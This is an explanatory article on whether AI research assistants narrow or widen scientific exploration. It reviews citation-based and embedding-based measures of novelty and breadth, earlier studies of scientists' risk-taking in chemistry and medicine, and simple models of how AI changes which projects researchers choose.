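# Will AI research assistants narrow or widen the directions science explores?

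## What narrowing and widening mean, and how they are measured

A research direction is a question, an object of study or an approach that a group of papers pursues, such as the structure of one family of proteins or the use of satellite images to date lava flows. Scientists choose directions under uncertainty. The further a project is from known work, the less it can draw on existing data, tested methods and colleagues who will understand the result, and the more its results vary. In 1991 the organisation theorist James March gave the two options their usual names, "exploitation" for further work on what is already known and "exploration" for a search where little is known. He warned that organisations refine exploitation faster than exploration, which makes them "effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run" (quoted in Li, Lin and Wu, 2025, *Can Recombination Displace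 Dominant Scientific Ideas?*).

Science narrows when researchers as a group cover fewer directions, or directions closer together, and widens when they cover more. AI assistance could push science either way. AI systems learn from data, so they tend to help most where data are already plentiful. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that natural-science papers using AI cover 4.63% less topical ground than papers without it. But AI can also make it easier to start a project far from a researcher's past work, by summarising an unfamiliar literature in minutes or predicting a quantity that would otherwise have to be measured in a laboratory. The effect depends on the kind of AI, the group of papers and, to an uncomfortable degree, the measure.

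### Three kinds of AI assistance

Specialised predictors learn from one kind of data and return one kind of answer. AlphaFold, the most famous example, learned from known protein structures to predict unknown ones. The scientist still picks the question. The predictor changes how much work one step of the research takes, mainly for objects that resemble its training data.

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT help people search and summarise the literature and draft or revise text. They directly affect what scientists read and how they write, but only indirectly affect what they study.

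An AI research agent is a language model set up to search literature, propose ideas, run experiments or write papers with little human help. The agent itself may propose the research direction, and copies of one model may propose nearly the same direction to many laboratories.

Few studies cover all of these. Hao and colleagues count AI-augmented papers, meaning papers outside AI research that use AI as a method. The most common methods in their data include support vector machines and principal component analysis, techniques for sorting and compressing data that long predate chatbots. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, instead estimate how much of a paper's text resembles the output of a language model. A biologist who counts cells with a neural network and writes every sentence by hand uses AI by Hao and colleagues' measure but hardly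 at all by Yan and Ni's, and the reverse is true of a chemist who uses AI only for writing. The two studies could therefore reach different results without contradicting each other.

### A paper's novelty and a field's breadth

Novelty is how far a single paper or idea departs from earlier work. Topical breadth is how widely a set of papers spreads over possible subjects, so it doesn't apply to a single paper.

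Individual papers can move further from known work while the group of papers becomes less varied. Suppose known work is a point on a map, and ten scientists stand evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around it, so that those on opposite sides are 2 apart. If all ten then move to the same spot at distance 2 from known work, each paper's distance from known work doubles, but the spread of the group falls to zero. An editor who read the ten papers one at a time would see that each was a bold departure, but could miss that all ten made the same one.

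Experimenters usually score AI-generated ideas one by one. A language model could do very well on such a test and still narrow a field if it gives everyone who consults it the same bold idea.

Novelty and breadth can only be judged against a point of comparison. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) assumes that a paper is novel only relative to some body of prior work, so a method long used in statistics can be new to cardiology. The comparison is harder to make for breadth. Papers that use AI can cover a narrower range of topics than papers that do not, while the field as a whole covers as much as before, because the AI papers were added to the others. To say that AI narrowed the field, one has to know what its scientists would have worked on without AI, which no database records.

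### Looking back along citations: atypical pairs

Many measures start from a citation network, in which every paper is a point and every reference is an arrow from a later paper to an earlier one. Researchers can follow the arrows from a paper to see what it drew on, or look at the arrows pointing to it to see how later papers used it.

Looking back gives recombinant novelty, the novelty that comes from joining pieces of earlier knowledge that authors rarely join. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured it across 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of references in each paper, noted the two journals, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred that year. They then shuffled the citation links at random many times, keeping fixed how many citations each paper gave and received and how these were spread over time. The shuffled networks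 show how often a pair would turn up by chance. The score of a pair is

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

In 1980, the pairing of the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* scored 21.55, which made it very conventional. The pairing of *Tetrahedron* with *Life Sciences* scored −17.67, meaning that it occurred much less often than expected by chance.

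A paper with thirty references has hundreds of such pairs. Their median describes the bulk of the reference list, and their 10th percentile describes its most unusual part. In the 1990s only 2.67% of papers had a median below zero, but 40.7% had a 10th percentile below zero, so the same literature looks much more conventional by the median than by the 10th percentile. Li and colleagues use the 10th percentile with its sign reversed, so that a higher number means a more atypical paper. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann and colleagues, 2019) examines a rival score, which counts only new journal pairs and gives a pair more weight when other authors cite its two journals alongside very different sets of journals.

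Either way, the score is based on the reference list and reflects little about the idea. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a founding document of computer science, had seven references, all to mainstream mathematics and logic. Li and colleagues point out that the paper would score very low.

### Looking forward: the CD index

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, devised the CD index for patents, and others soon carried it over to papers. The intuition is that if a work breaks with the past, later authors who cite it will stop citing what it built on. Each later paper gets a score of +1 if it cites the work and none of the work's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average. With i, j and k for the numbers of papers in these groups,

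CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

It runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to +1 (fully disruptive). Some researchers, including Yan and Ni, drop k and use (i − j) / (i + j).

Suppose ten later papers cite a work, and seven of them don't cite its references while three do. The simplified index is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. If ten more papers cite the references but not the work, the full index adds them to the denominator and falls to 4 / 20 = 0.2. Two researchers can therefore correctly report 0.4 and 0.2 for the same work if they use different versions of the index. *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) notes that papers citing only the references change the size of the index but never its sign.

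The index matches expectations for some famous papers. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.96 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix, which pushed aside a rival model of DNA, and −0.005 for the 2001 draft of the human genome, which organised and extended existing knowledge. When they asked 20 scholars to name disruptive papers, the nominated papers averaged 0.21, a score in the top 2% of all papers.

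Nominations of this kind pick out extremes, though, and the index does poorly on a broader test. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested whether eight versions of the index could pick out prizewinning and other honoured papers from 10.7 million. They measured how often a random honoured paper outscores a random other paper, where 50% is chance. The standard index averaged 47% over five groups of honoured papers, and only 31% for the Lasker Awards in medicine. Plain citation counts averaged 95%. No version met both of the main criteria, which were to beat chance and to add something to the citation count. Prizes go to well-known papers, which favours citation counts, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a prize is only a stand-in for disruption. Even so, these results are a strong reason not to use the index to rank individual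 papers.

Several defects explain the result. The index captures the direction of a work's influence and leaves out its size, so three citing papers, two of which skip the references, are enough for a score of 0.33. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, use this example, and they add a more awkward one. In the data behind a recent paper on ageing scientists, the countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers are Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), against 26.9% for China. They suspect that the index is picking up referencing habits in small or poorly funded research systems. (Funk and Owen-Smith did offer a variant that multiplies by the number of citing papers. In the worked example it gives 0.2 × 10 = 2.)

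Missing data can also inflate the score. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that if a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't record any later work as citing both the paper and its references, so the paper gets the maximum score by definition.

Researchers disagree about how the length of reference lists affects the CD index. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that the index falls mechanically as lists grow, and they propose a replacement that reverses the well-known finding that large teams are less disruptive. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the replacement rises with list length and that the original finding holds when they control for length. Zhou and colleagues find that the old index tends to fall as lists grow, while the new one tends to rise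 more strongly. If language models change how many references authors include, the CD index may change without any change in the science.

A citation to a paper counts as "disruptive" when the citing work cites none of the paper's own references. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that 74% of such citations also leave out everything that had built on the paper. They interpret these as cases where researchers use a self-contained component, such as a piece of software or a dataset. A paper can therefore look disruptive because it supplied a useful tool, even if it displaced no earlier work.

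### Measures of spread and concentration

Other measures start from the text. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text in a space where similar texts lie close together. Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers with SPECTER 2.0, a model trained on scientific literature. For a batch of n papers at positions x₁ to xₙ, they compute the centroid c, which is the average position, and then the knowledge extent:

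knowledge extent = the largest distance ‖xᵢ − c‖ in the batch.

A larger set of papers is more likely to contain an outlier, so the researchers compare random samples of 1,000 papers that use AI and 1,000 that don't, and repeat the sampling 1,000 times. For the ten scientists on the circle, knowledge extent falls from 1 to 0.

Because it is a maximum, knowledge extent depends heavily on one paper. Entropy makes up for this. Sort the papers into topics, let p be the share of papers in each topic, and compute H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when all papers share a topic and highest when they divide evenly. The Herfindahl index, Σ p², runs the other way and reaches 1 at full concentration. Three made-up arrangements of ten papers show how the measures behave:

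| Arrangement of ten papers | Knowledge extent | Entropy | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a circle of radius 5, ten topics | 5 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| Nine at one point on one topic, one paper 10 away on another | 9 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| All at one point, one topic | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a field moves from the circle to the cluster with a lone outlier, its knowledge extent nearly doubles while its entropy falls sharply. Entropy has a weakness too, because it doesn't account for the distance between topics. Ten neighbouring questions in cancer genetics score the same 2.30 as ten questions from ten different sciences, provided the analyst labels them as ten topics. What entropy measures also depends on the data it is applied to. Hao and colleagues apply it to batches of papers to measure breadth, while Yan and Ni apply it to the fields of the works that papers cite to measure how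 widely authors draw their sources.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one member has everything. For n papers with citation counts y, it is the sum of |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs (counting each pair in both orders), divided by 2n² times the average count. Hao and colleagues compute it for citations, so it does not measure how evenly papers are spread across topics. If ten papers cover ten different topics, and one has 91 citations while the other nine have 1 each, the Gini coefficient is 0.81 even though the papers are spread across the topics as evenly as possible.

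Hao and colleagues also measure what they call follow-on engagement, the share of possible citation links that exist among the papers citing the same work. Ten citing papers allow 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links. If nine of those links exist, engagement is 20%. A low figure suggests that researchers are using the same work without building on each other.

Embeddings can also measure novelty, for instance as the distance from a paper to the most similar earlier paper. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) reports that a text-based score agreed better with experts' novelty tags than the atypical-pairs score did. Liu and Zhai tested such scores by planting copies of a paper's content in the prior literature and checking whether its novelty score fell. Two embedding measures detected whole copies and paraphrases almost every time. They were less reliable when paraphrases of a quarter of the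 paper's claims were scattered across different earlier papers, with scores falling in only 66% and 53% of cases.

Human and AI judgments of novelty both have problems as measures. Liu and Zhai looked at reviewers' novelty ratings at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Among the papers on which reviewers agreed most strongly, 93.5% were either rated high in technical novelty and accepted or rated low and rejected, so the ratings are hard to tell apart from a general verdict on quality. AI judges disagree with each other. In *rTaste* (2026), two language models searched the literature and labelled 415 proposed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 387 of them as distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 298 that way. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

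### Why two measures can move in opposite directions

Li and colleagues computed atypicality and disruption for about 40 million journal articles. Between 1965 and 2020, the share of atypical papers rose from 20% to 50%, while the share with a positive CD index fell from 50% to under 20%. A reader with only the atypicality figures would conclude that science was exploring more, but one with only the disruption figures would conclude the opposite. Among 3,382 articles with both a preprint and a later version, those whose references became more atypical between versions also tended to become less disruptive.

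Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that a new idea can displace an old one only if it serves the same purpose, so displacement happens between closely related ideas. In their data, 52% of highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference, compared with the 1.4% expected by chance.

Some of the opposition, however, may be an effect of the arithmetic. Suppose the work with a full index of 4/20 is revised without changing its finding, and the revision adds one famous reference from a distant field that 80 other papers cite. The unusual journal pairing can raise the work's atypicality, while the full index drops to 4/100, or 0.04. If two of the seven papers that had cited none of the earlier references also cite the famous one, they change groups and the simplified index falls from 0.4 to zero.

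Atypicality describes the earlier work a paper draws on, the CD index describes how later authors used the paper, knowledge extent describes how widely a set of papers is spread, and the Gini coefficient describes how unevenly citations are distributed among papers. These measures need not move together, so a claim that AI "narrows science" means little unless we know which of them changed.

### What no measure covers

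None of these measures depends on whether a paper is true or important. A fabricated result on an obscure topic increases knowledge extent as much as a real one, and an author could get a high atypicality score by citing journals at random. Breadth is also not good in itself. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can help replication and speed up solid answers to core questions.

The largest gap in these measures is work that never became a paper. A question that nobody asked has no citations and no embedding, so a map of the published literature cannot show how many possible questions remain unexplored. The map would not change if AI let a laboratory try and abandon twenty distant ideas in a month, or if it drew scientists away from a question they would otherwise have studied. Hao and colleagues think the questions most at risk of being neglected are those about the origins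 of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce.

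## Citation-network studies of risk-taking before AI assistants

Scientists favoured safe projects long before language models existed. Judging whether AI makes them more cautious requires knowing how cautious they already were, and the most detailed record comes from biomedical chemistry.

### A map of chemistry

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; final version in the *American Sociological Review*, 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans built a network of chemicals from 6,455,756 abstracts in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles. The library labels articles with the chemicals they deal with, and the researchers linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network held 181,078 chemicals and nearly 85 million links.

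They then classed every link in every new article by what the network already contained:

| Link in a new article | Meaning | Share of links, 1983–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | It involves a chemical that is new to the network | 1.8% |
| New link | Both chemicals are known, but no earlier article joined them | 12.4% |
| Repeat link | An earlier article had already joined them | 85.8% |

New and repeat links can each be a "consolidation", which joins two chemicals in the same cluster, or a "bridge", which joins chemicals in different clusters. This brings the total to five strategies. An algorithm found the clusters, which roughly match subfields, by simulating a walker who follows links at random and identifying the groups of chemicals in which the walker lingers. A 2007 article that showed how a small protein fragment protects nerve cells from kainic acid, a poison, counts as a new consolidation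 because both substances already belonged to the same neurobiology cluster.

The imbalance looks smaller when counted by article, because one article can contain many links. More than 60% of articles made no new connection, according to PsyPost's *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research* (2015), a reprint of the university's own account.

The shares hardly changed in 25 years, although the number of untested links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. A scientist picking at random from all possible links in 2008 would have chosen a known one about once in 189 tries, but real scientists did so about six times in seven. Foster and colleagues fitted a model of an average scientist who chooses among the available links and finds some types more attractive than others. In the model, known links became much more attractive relative to new ones over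 the period, which they interpret as a growing focus on established knowledge.

That interpretation depends heavily on the denominator. The number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of chemicals, so ten times as many chemicals make about a hundred times as many pairs, most of them pointless. Scientists could not keep testing a constant share of them. The share of work that went to new links held steady, which in a growing literature means more new links every year. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* describes a similar balance for facts about compounds, genes and diseases. The literature grows along with the number of possible combinations, and the percentage of facts that scientists connect changes little. Scientists connect facts faster when those facts are already close together in the citation network.

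The pattern also appears outside the MEDLINE data on drugs and proteins. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, followed three decades of discoveries about how genes and proteins interact in baker's yeast, and found that researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. Yet the most-studied subjects also changed more often than chance would predict, so a field can shift its focus over the years even when its individual papers are conservative.

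### What a gamble paid

Risky work earned more citations when it was published. Foster and colleagues counted citations over three years and found an average of 8.38 for articles that only repeated known links, 11.00 for those with at least one new link, and 12.90 for those that introduced a new chemical. Citation counts also varied more for the rarer strategies, so a scientist who tried one had a better chance of writing a highly cited paper, but the result was harder to predict.

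These averages leave out every project that failed, since a failed project usually leaves no article. Foster and colleagues got round this by asking how often a risky project would have to succeed to be worth trying. Let p be the chance that a project ends in a publication. A scientist who cares only about expected citations is indifferent between a jump and a repeat when

p(jump) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38,

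which gives p(jump) = 0.65 × p(repeat). The same sum for a new link gives 0.76. If safe projects succeed 80% of the time, then, a project with a new link must succeed at least 61% of the time and a jump at least 52%. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that bold projects do so well, and conclude that the safe strategy usually wins. This is their judgement, because nobody in the study observed a failure rate.

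By that measure, scientists still take more risks than they should, which Foster and colleagues explain by suggesting that some take risks in pursuit of fame. They examined what the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published in the 30 years before the award. The winners introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. Winners of the most prestigious prizes, including the Nobel, also made more new links inside clusters, so their risks didn't always involve connecting distant areas. The comparison can't show that risk-taking caused the success, because the data don't separate out scientists who took the same risks and won nothing. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the high achievers were more far-sighted or "simply luckier".

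The three-year window also matters because novel papers tend to collect their citations late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined all research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They looked for articles that cited two journals no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals that were less closely related. About 11% of articles had at least one such pair. Over 15 years, the most novel articles were more likely than ordinary ones to be among the 1% most cited, and their citation counts varied more, but over short windows they were less likely to be among the most cited. They also appeared in less prestigious journals, and their citation advantage came from outside their own field.

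So the figure of 0.65 probably understates what risky work is worth to science. It may still be about right as a description of what a young researcher faces, because hiring committees don't wait 15 years to judge a candidate's work.

Novelty without a base in familiar work was a poor strategy for researchers seeking citations. Uzzi and colleagues compared how often each pair of cited journals appeared together with what chance would produce, and defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations after eight years. Papers whose references were mostly very conventional but included a few atypical pairs were hits about 9% of the time, close to twice the average. Papers with only one of these features were hits at near the average rate of 5%, and those with neither were hits about 2% of the time. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add atypical pairs to otherwise familiar references.

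### Why scientists play safe

The simplest explanation for scientists' caution is that their careers depend on publishing steadily, which safe projects make easier. Competition for funding adds to the pressure. Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?* recounts a 2014 essay in which four prominent US life scientists blamed "hypercompetition". The number of biomedical researchers kept rising while the real budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), their main funder, fell, which favored applicants who could guarantee results. The same article describes work by Lixia Yao and colleagues, who found that earlier allocations and research shaped US biomedical spending far more than current health needs did.

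Reviewers reinforce scientists' caution even when a funder asks them to reward new ideas. The NIH tells reviewers to score proposals for innovation, but John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research practices, called this "almost a joke" in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). He said that very little truly innovative work survives a panel of 30 well-established, well-funded people.

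Better-designed rewards might not fully solve the problem. When a project fails, a funder can't easily tell whether the scientist took a bold risk or did very little work. Rewarding only results keeps scientists working, but it also penalizes failure and steers them towards projects where effort reliably produces visible results. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom considers what would happen if scientists billed their hours as lawyers do. They would have more security and might take more risks, but most academics would hate the supervision. He argues that scientists left to run their own affairs will not choose the rewards that would get the most out of science.

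Some caution may be good science, however. Daniele Fanelli, another Stanford researcher, told Inside Science that an observational study can't establish whether scientists choose conservative experiments because of policy or because those experiments make scientific sense. Ioannidis added that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruption. A repeated link can also be a replication, which medicine needs.

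### Searching the same ground faster

Judging whether scientists are too cautious requires an estimate of how they would have fared with another strategy. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, tried to estimate this by simulation. They built a similar network from more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents on more than 30,000 molecules, by Nautilus's count. They treated science as a sequence of experiments, each testing one possible link.

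The science writer Philip Ball explains the method in an article for chemists, *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. The team described each search strategy with five parameters, such as how strongly it favoured molecules at the centre of the network. A strategy was more efficient if it needed fewer experiments to uncover a given share of the links now known. The team first estimated the strategy scientists had actually followed, then ran thousands of alternatives on a supercomputer.

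Real scientists concentrated increasingly on central molecules and their neighbours. In the simulations, the efficient strategies instead became riskier and tested more distant pairs as the field matured. For example, ten molecules make 45 pairs. When scientists have tested 5 of them, a pair picked at random has an 89% chance of being new. When they have tested 40, the chance is 11%, and it makes sense to look elsewhere. A conservative strategy that suits a young field can therefore waste effort once the field matures. Publishing failures also helped in the simulations, because scientists might otherwise repeat experiments that had already failed.

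The simulation scores strategies by how fast they find links that scientists eventually found, so it gives no credit for discoveries nobody has made. It also treats all links as equally valuable. Ball points out that a chemist who works out how a known drug acts may do something very useful without adding a link. The simulation is good evidence that the search was slow by this measure, but whether finding the links faster would have helped medicine is a harder question.

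For AI, the finding about timing matters more than any single optimum. An assistant that steers people towards well-documented molecules would do the least harm in a new field and the most in a mature one, and training data are concentrated in mature fields.

### The dispute over falling disruption

Citation patterns suggest that science has changed much more than the steady shares in chemistry imply. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) computed the CD index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The index is high when later works cite a work but not its references. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the literature grew, so their share shrank.

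The researchers blamed narrow reading more than a shortage of new work. Leahey told the University of Arizona, in *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*, that scientists struggle to keep up with the literature and that their careers make it hard to read outside their subfields. Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study* also lists "publish or perish" among the suspected causes. If narrow reading is to blame, an AI system that reads widely for scientists could help.

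But the fall may be partly due to errors in the data. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that many records had no references. These records, which were more common among older papers, automatically get the maximum score of 1. A plotting error had hidden them from the charts, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues checked the original documents, most contained references that the database had missed.

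Suppose, as a made-up example, that papers with complete records always have an average disruption score of 0.05, and that papers whose records lack references score 1. If 20 of every 100 early records lack references, the early average is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. If only 2 of every 100 later records do, the later average is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.07. Measured disruption falls by about 70% only because fewer records lack references.

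Park, Leahey and Funk answered their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They removed the papers without references, used the dataset and the version of the index that their critics preferred, and still found a decline. They also objected that the critics' dataset had nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. Their statistical tests are weak evidence, since almost any trend is significant across millions of papers, but they argue that the remaining decline is also large in practical terms.

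Many of the earlier studies that found a decline use the same index, and so share its faults. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a later inventory, lists as its oldest entry the patent study in which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the index. Bowen and colleagues (2019) offer more independent support, because they measured the disruptive potential of US patents from the patents' wording. By 2010 it had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Reference lists can't explain that result, though it covers only patents.

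There has probably been some decline, but less than the original figure of more than 90%. How much it matters is less clear, because the index has a poor record of identifying important papers. Larrègue and Gingras also cite a 2026 study by Leibel and colleagues that found no correlation between disruption indices and researchers' assessments of their own work.

### Ageing scientists

An older workforce could have narrowed science even without computers. Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, followed 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. The chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10% started at about 25% for early-career researchers and fell sharply with career age in every field they examined. Older scientists combined existing ideas more often, so a scientist's work can look more novel but less disruptive as their career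 goes on.

Cui and colleagues also compared the age of the works that US and British scientists cited before and after the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. They concluded that the change caused a lasting shift towards older literature in the US.

Larrègue and Gingras dispute this on several grounds. The difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and was about 0.3 years. When they extended the series, they found that the age of references had been rising in both countries since well before 1994, with no visible break that year. In Web of Science data for 1995 to 2024, references averaged 10 years old in the US and 9.9 in the UK. France, Germany and Switzerland kept mandatory retirement, yet none scores higher on disruption than the US.

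Their objections seriously weaken the retirement claim. The fall in disruption over a career is better supported as a pattern in citations, but its meaning depends on the index. Younger scientists may overturn more ideas, or they may just cite differently. Fang and Evans re-examined the ageing result with several related indices and likewise call for reassessing earlier conclusions about the causes of innovation. An ageing workforce complicates studies of AI because it was changing citation patterns during the same years that AI methods spread.

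### The dispute over online journals

Researchers had already argued about whether a new information tool narrows science. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), James Evans, who also worked on both chemistry studies, combined 34 million articles with records of when journals went online. As more issues went online, authors cited more recent work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. He suggested that readers of paper journals had come across work by chance as they browsed, while online searches and links took people quickly to prevailing opinion. Evans later argued more generally in *A crowded frontier* that rapid circulation brings scientists to the same frontier, where they imagine the same combinations of ideas.

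Physicists crowded into one topic in this way in December 2015, after two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, announced hints of a new particle. Nautilus reports that by the end of the month, 123 preprints had cited one team's paper.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, studied more than 27 million papers and found that citations had become less concentrated. In medicine, the most-cited 24% of papers from 1990 received 80% of citations in the first two years. For papers from 2005, the most-cited 33% received that share. Over the same period, the percentage of papers accounting for 80% of citations rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. More papers also received at least one citation. Only the humanities showed no clear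 trend.

Larivière and colleagues also used the Herfindahl index, the sum of each paper's squared share of citations, because Evans had used it. It fell too, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that citations became more evenly spread, because the index also falls as the number of papers grows. If 1,000 papers are cited equally, the index is 0.001, and if the number of papers doubles, it drops to 0.0005 even though citations are still equal. Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that the long fall reflects the growth in the number of papers. They also found that the index rose in medicine and the natural sciences during both world wars, when scientists published less.

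Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, used a wider set of checks and again found that concentration was falling, mainly because fewer articles went uncited. They traced the decline in uncited articles to the growing weight of Asia and Europe in science. The overall trend is well supported, but if it comes from changes in who is publishing, it is weak evidence of how online search affected an individual scientist's reading.

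Evans studied how citations changed as journals went online, while his critics studied how they changed overall. Larivière and colleagues concede that they did not include online availability in their analysis, though they suspect that Evans's effect is marginal or an artefact. Both findings could be true. If, without online journals, it would have taken 36% of the medical papers from 2005 to account for 80% of citations, then the actual figure of 33% would mean that citation was broader than in 1990 but that going online had narrowed it.

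The same confusion can arise with claims about AI. Hao and colleagues, including Evans, found that AI papers cover less ground than other papers. Their finding could hold even if science as a whole were spreading out. Evidence that science is contracting would not confirm it either, since chemists' preference for safe research and the ageing of the workforce both predate ChatGPT.

The effect of online journals was in one respect easier to study than the effect of AI, because publishers decided when a journal went online and most readers had no say. Scientists decide for themselves whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been working on crowded, data-rich questions. To separate the effect of AI from these existing differences, researchers need cases in which AI reached some fields or laboratories before others for reasons unrelated to their research topics. They also need to check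 that the way databases record papers did not change at the same time.

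## Models of how AI changes which projects scientists choose

Foster and colleagues asked how often a risky project has to succeed before it is worth trying. AI changes the answer by changing the chances of success, the time a project takes and the rewards that follow. Several small models of these changes give different results on whether AI narrows or widens research, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about who uses the AI and which projects it helps.

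### Where a tool helps most

The simplest model comes from Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. A researcher can take on one project. Each candidate lies at some distance z from existing knowledge, and a larger z means thinner evidence, as with a protein that has few known relatives. The researcher chooses the project with the highest expected payoff:

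payoff = chance of success × value of success − cost.

AI enters through a ratio,

r(z) = chance of success with the tool / chance without it.

Sun and colleagues call a tool data-reinforcing if r falls as z grows, which means it helps most where evidence is already plentiful. They call it frontier-expanding if r rises with z.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects that need the same resources. The near project has a 0.6 chance of success and a value of 1, and the far project has a 0.1 chance and a value of 5, so their expected values are 0.6 and 0.5. A tool that multiplies the near project's chance by 1.4 and the far project's by 1.1 raises the expected values to 0.84 and 0.55. The far project is now more likely to succeed, but the researcher has even less reason to choose it because the near project has improved more. If the tool instead multiplies the chances by 1.1 and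 2, the expected values become 0.66 and 1.0, and the far project is the better choice.

A tool can be frontier-expanding by this definition without changing which project the researcher chooses. With multipliers of 1.1 for the near project and 1.3 for the far one, the near project still comes out ahead, 0.66 to 0.65. In this example, the researcher switches only if the far multiplier is more than 1.2 times the near one.

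Very good tools tend to help distant projects more, though, because a project that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by at most a factor of 1.67, whereas one that succeeds 10% of the time can improve tenfold. When projects differ in cost, even a tool that multiplies both chances of success by the same factor can change which project is the better choice. Suppose the near project succeeds 60% of the time, is worth 1 and costs 0.1, while the far one succeeds 10% of the time, is worth 8 and costs 0.4. The near project has the higher expected value after costs, 0.5 against 0.4. If a tool multiplies both chances by 1.6, the far project moves slightly ahead, 0.88 against 0.86.

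Sun and colleagues define r using the chances of success that researchers perceive. If a tool makes confident but wrong predictions about distant targets, researchers may attempt more distant projects and fail at more of them.

The model doesn't predict which tools will be of which kind, so researchers have to measure r. Sun and colleagues classify the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold2 as frontier-expanding, partly because a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after its release. Their example of a data-reinforcing tool is molecular replacement, an older technique that uses a known structure as a template to recover information that X-ray measurements leave out. It works well when the structure of a close relative of the protein is known and adds little otherwise. A high average benchmark score doesn't show which kind a tool is, since the tool could earn it entirely on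 easy, well-documented cases. The answer may also differ between fields and between steps of the same project. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast data-rich biology with physics, where anomalies are sparse. They also contrast strong design aids with weaker tools for generating questions.

### Faster starts and faster finishes

AI can also change which projects scientists choose just by saving them time. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) adapts ecologists' model of foraging animals. In the model, a scientist spends a fixed "discovery phase" finding out what a project is worth, then either drops it or spends more time developing it. The best policy maximizes the value gained per unit of time over a long run of projects.

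Whether AI leads a scientist to drop weak projects depends on which phase of research it shortens. Suppose discovery takes 12 months and shows whether a project is worth 2 or 10, which are equally likely, and development takes another 4 months. Developing every project yields an average of 6 per 16 months, or 0.375 a month. Developing only the good ones yields an average of 5 per 14 months, or 0.357 a month, so the scientist should finish every project. If AI halves the discovery phase, the rates become 0.60 for developing every project and 0.625 for developing only the good ones, so the scientist should drop the weak ones. If AI halves the development phase instead, the rates become 0.43 and 0.38, and the scientist should still finish every project.

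The set-up can be extended to include distance. Suppose distant projects are the gamble between 2 and 10, and near projects are always worth 6. At first both kinds yield 0.375 a month. Once discovery takes half as long, near projects yield 0.60 and distant ones 0.625, because the scientist can abandon the distant failures early. An assistant that shortens the reading and preliminary tests could therefore favour distant work without making any project more likely to succeed. One that only speeds up the writing would leave the two tied. This assumes that the scientist is able to drop half of what they start, which is harder for a postdoc who needs steady papers than for a large laboratory.

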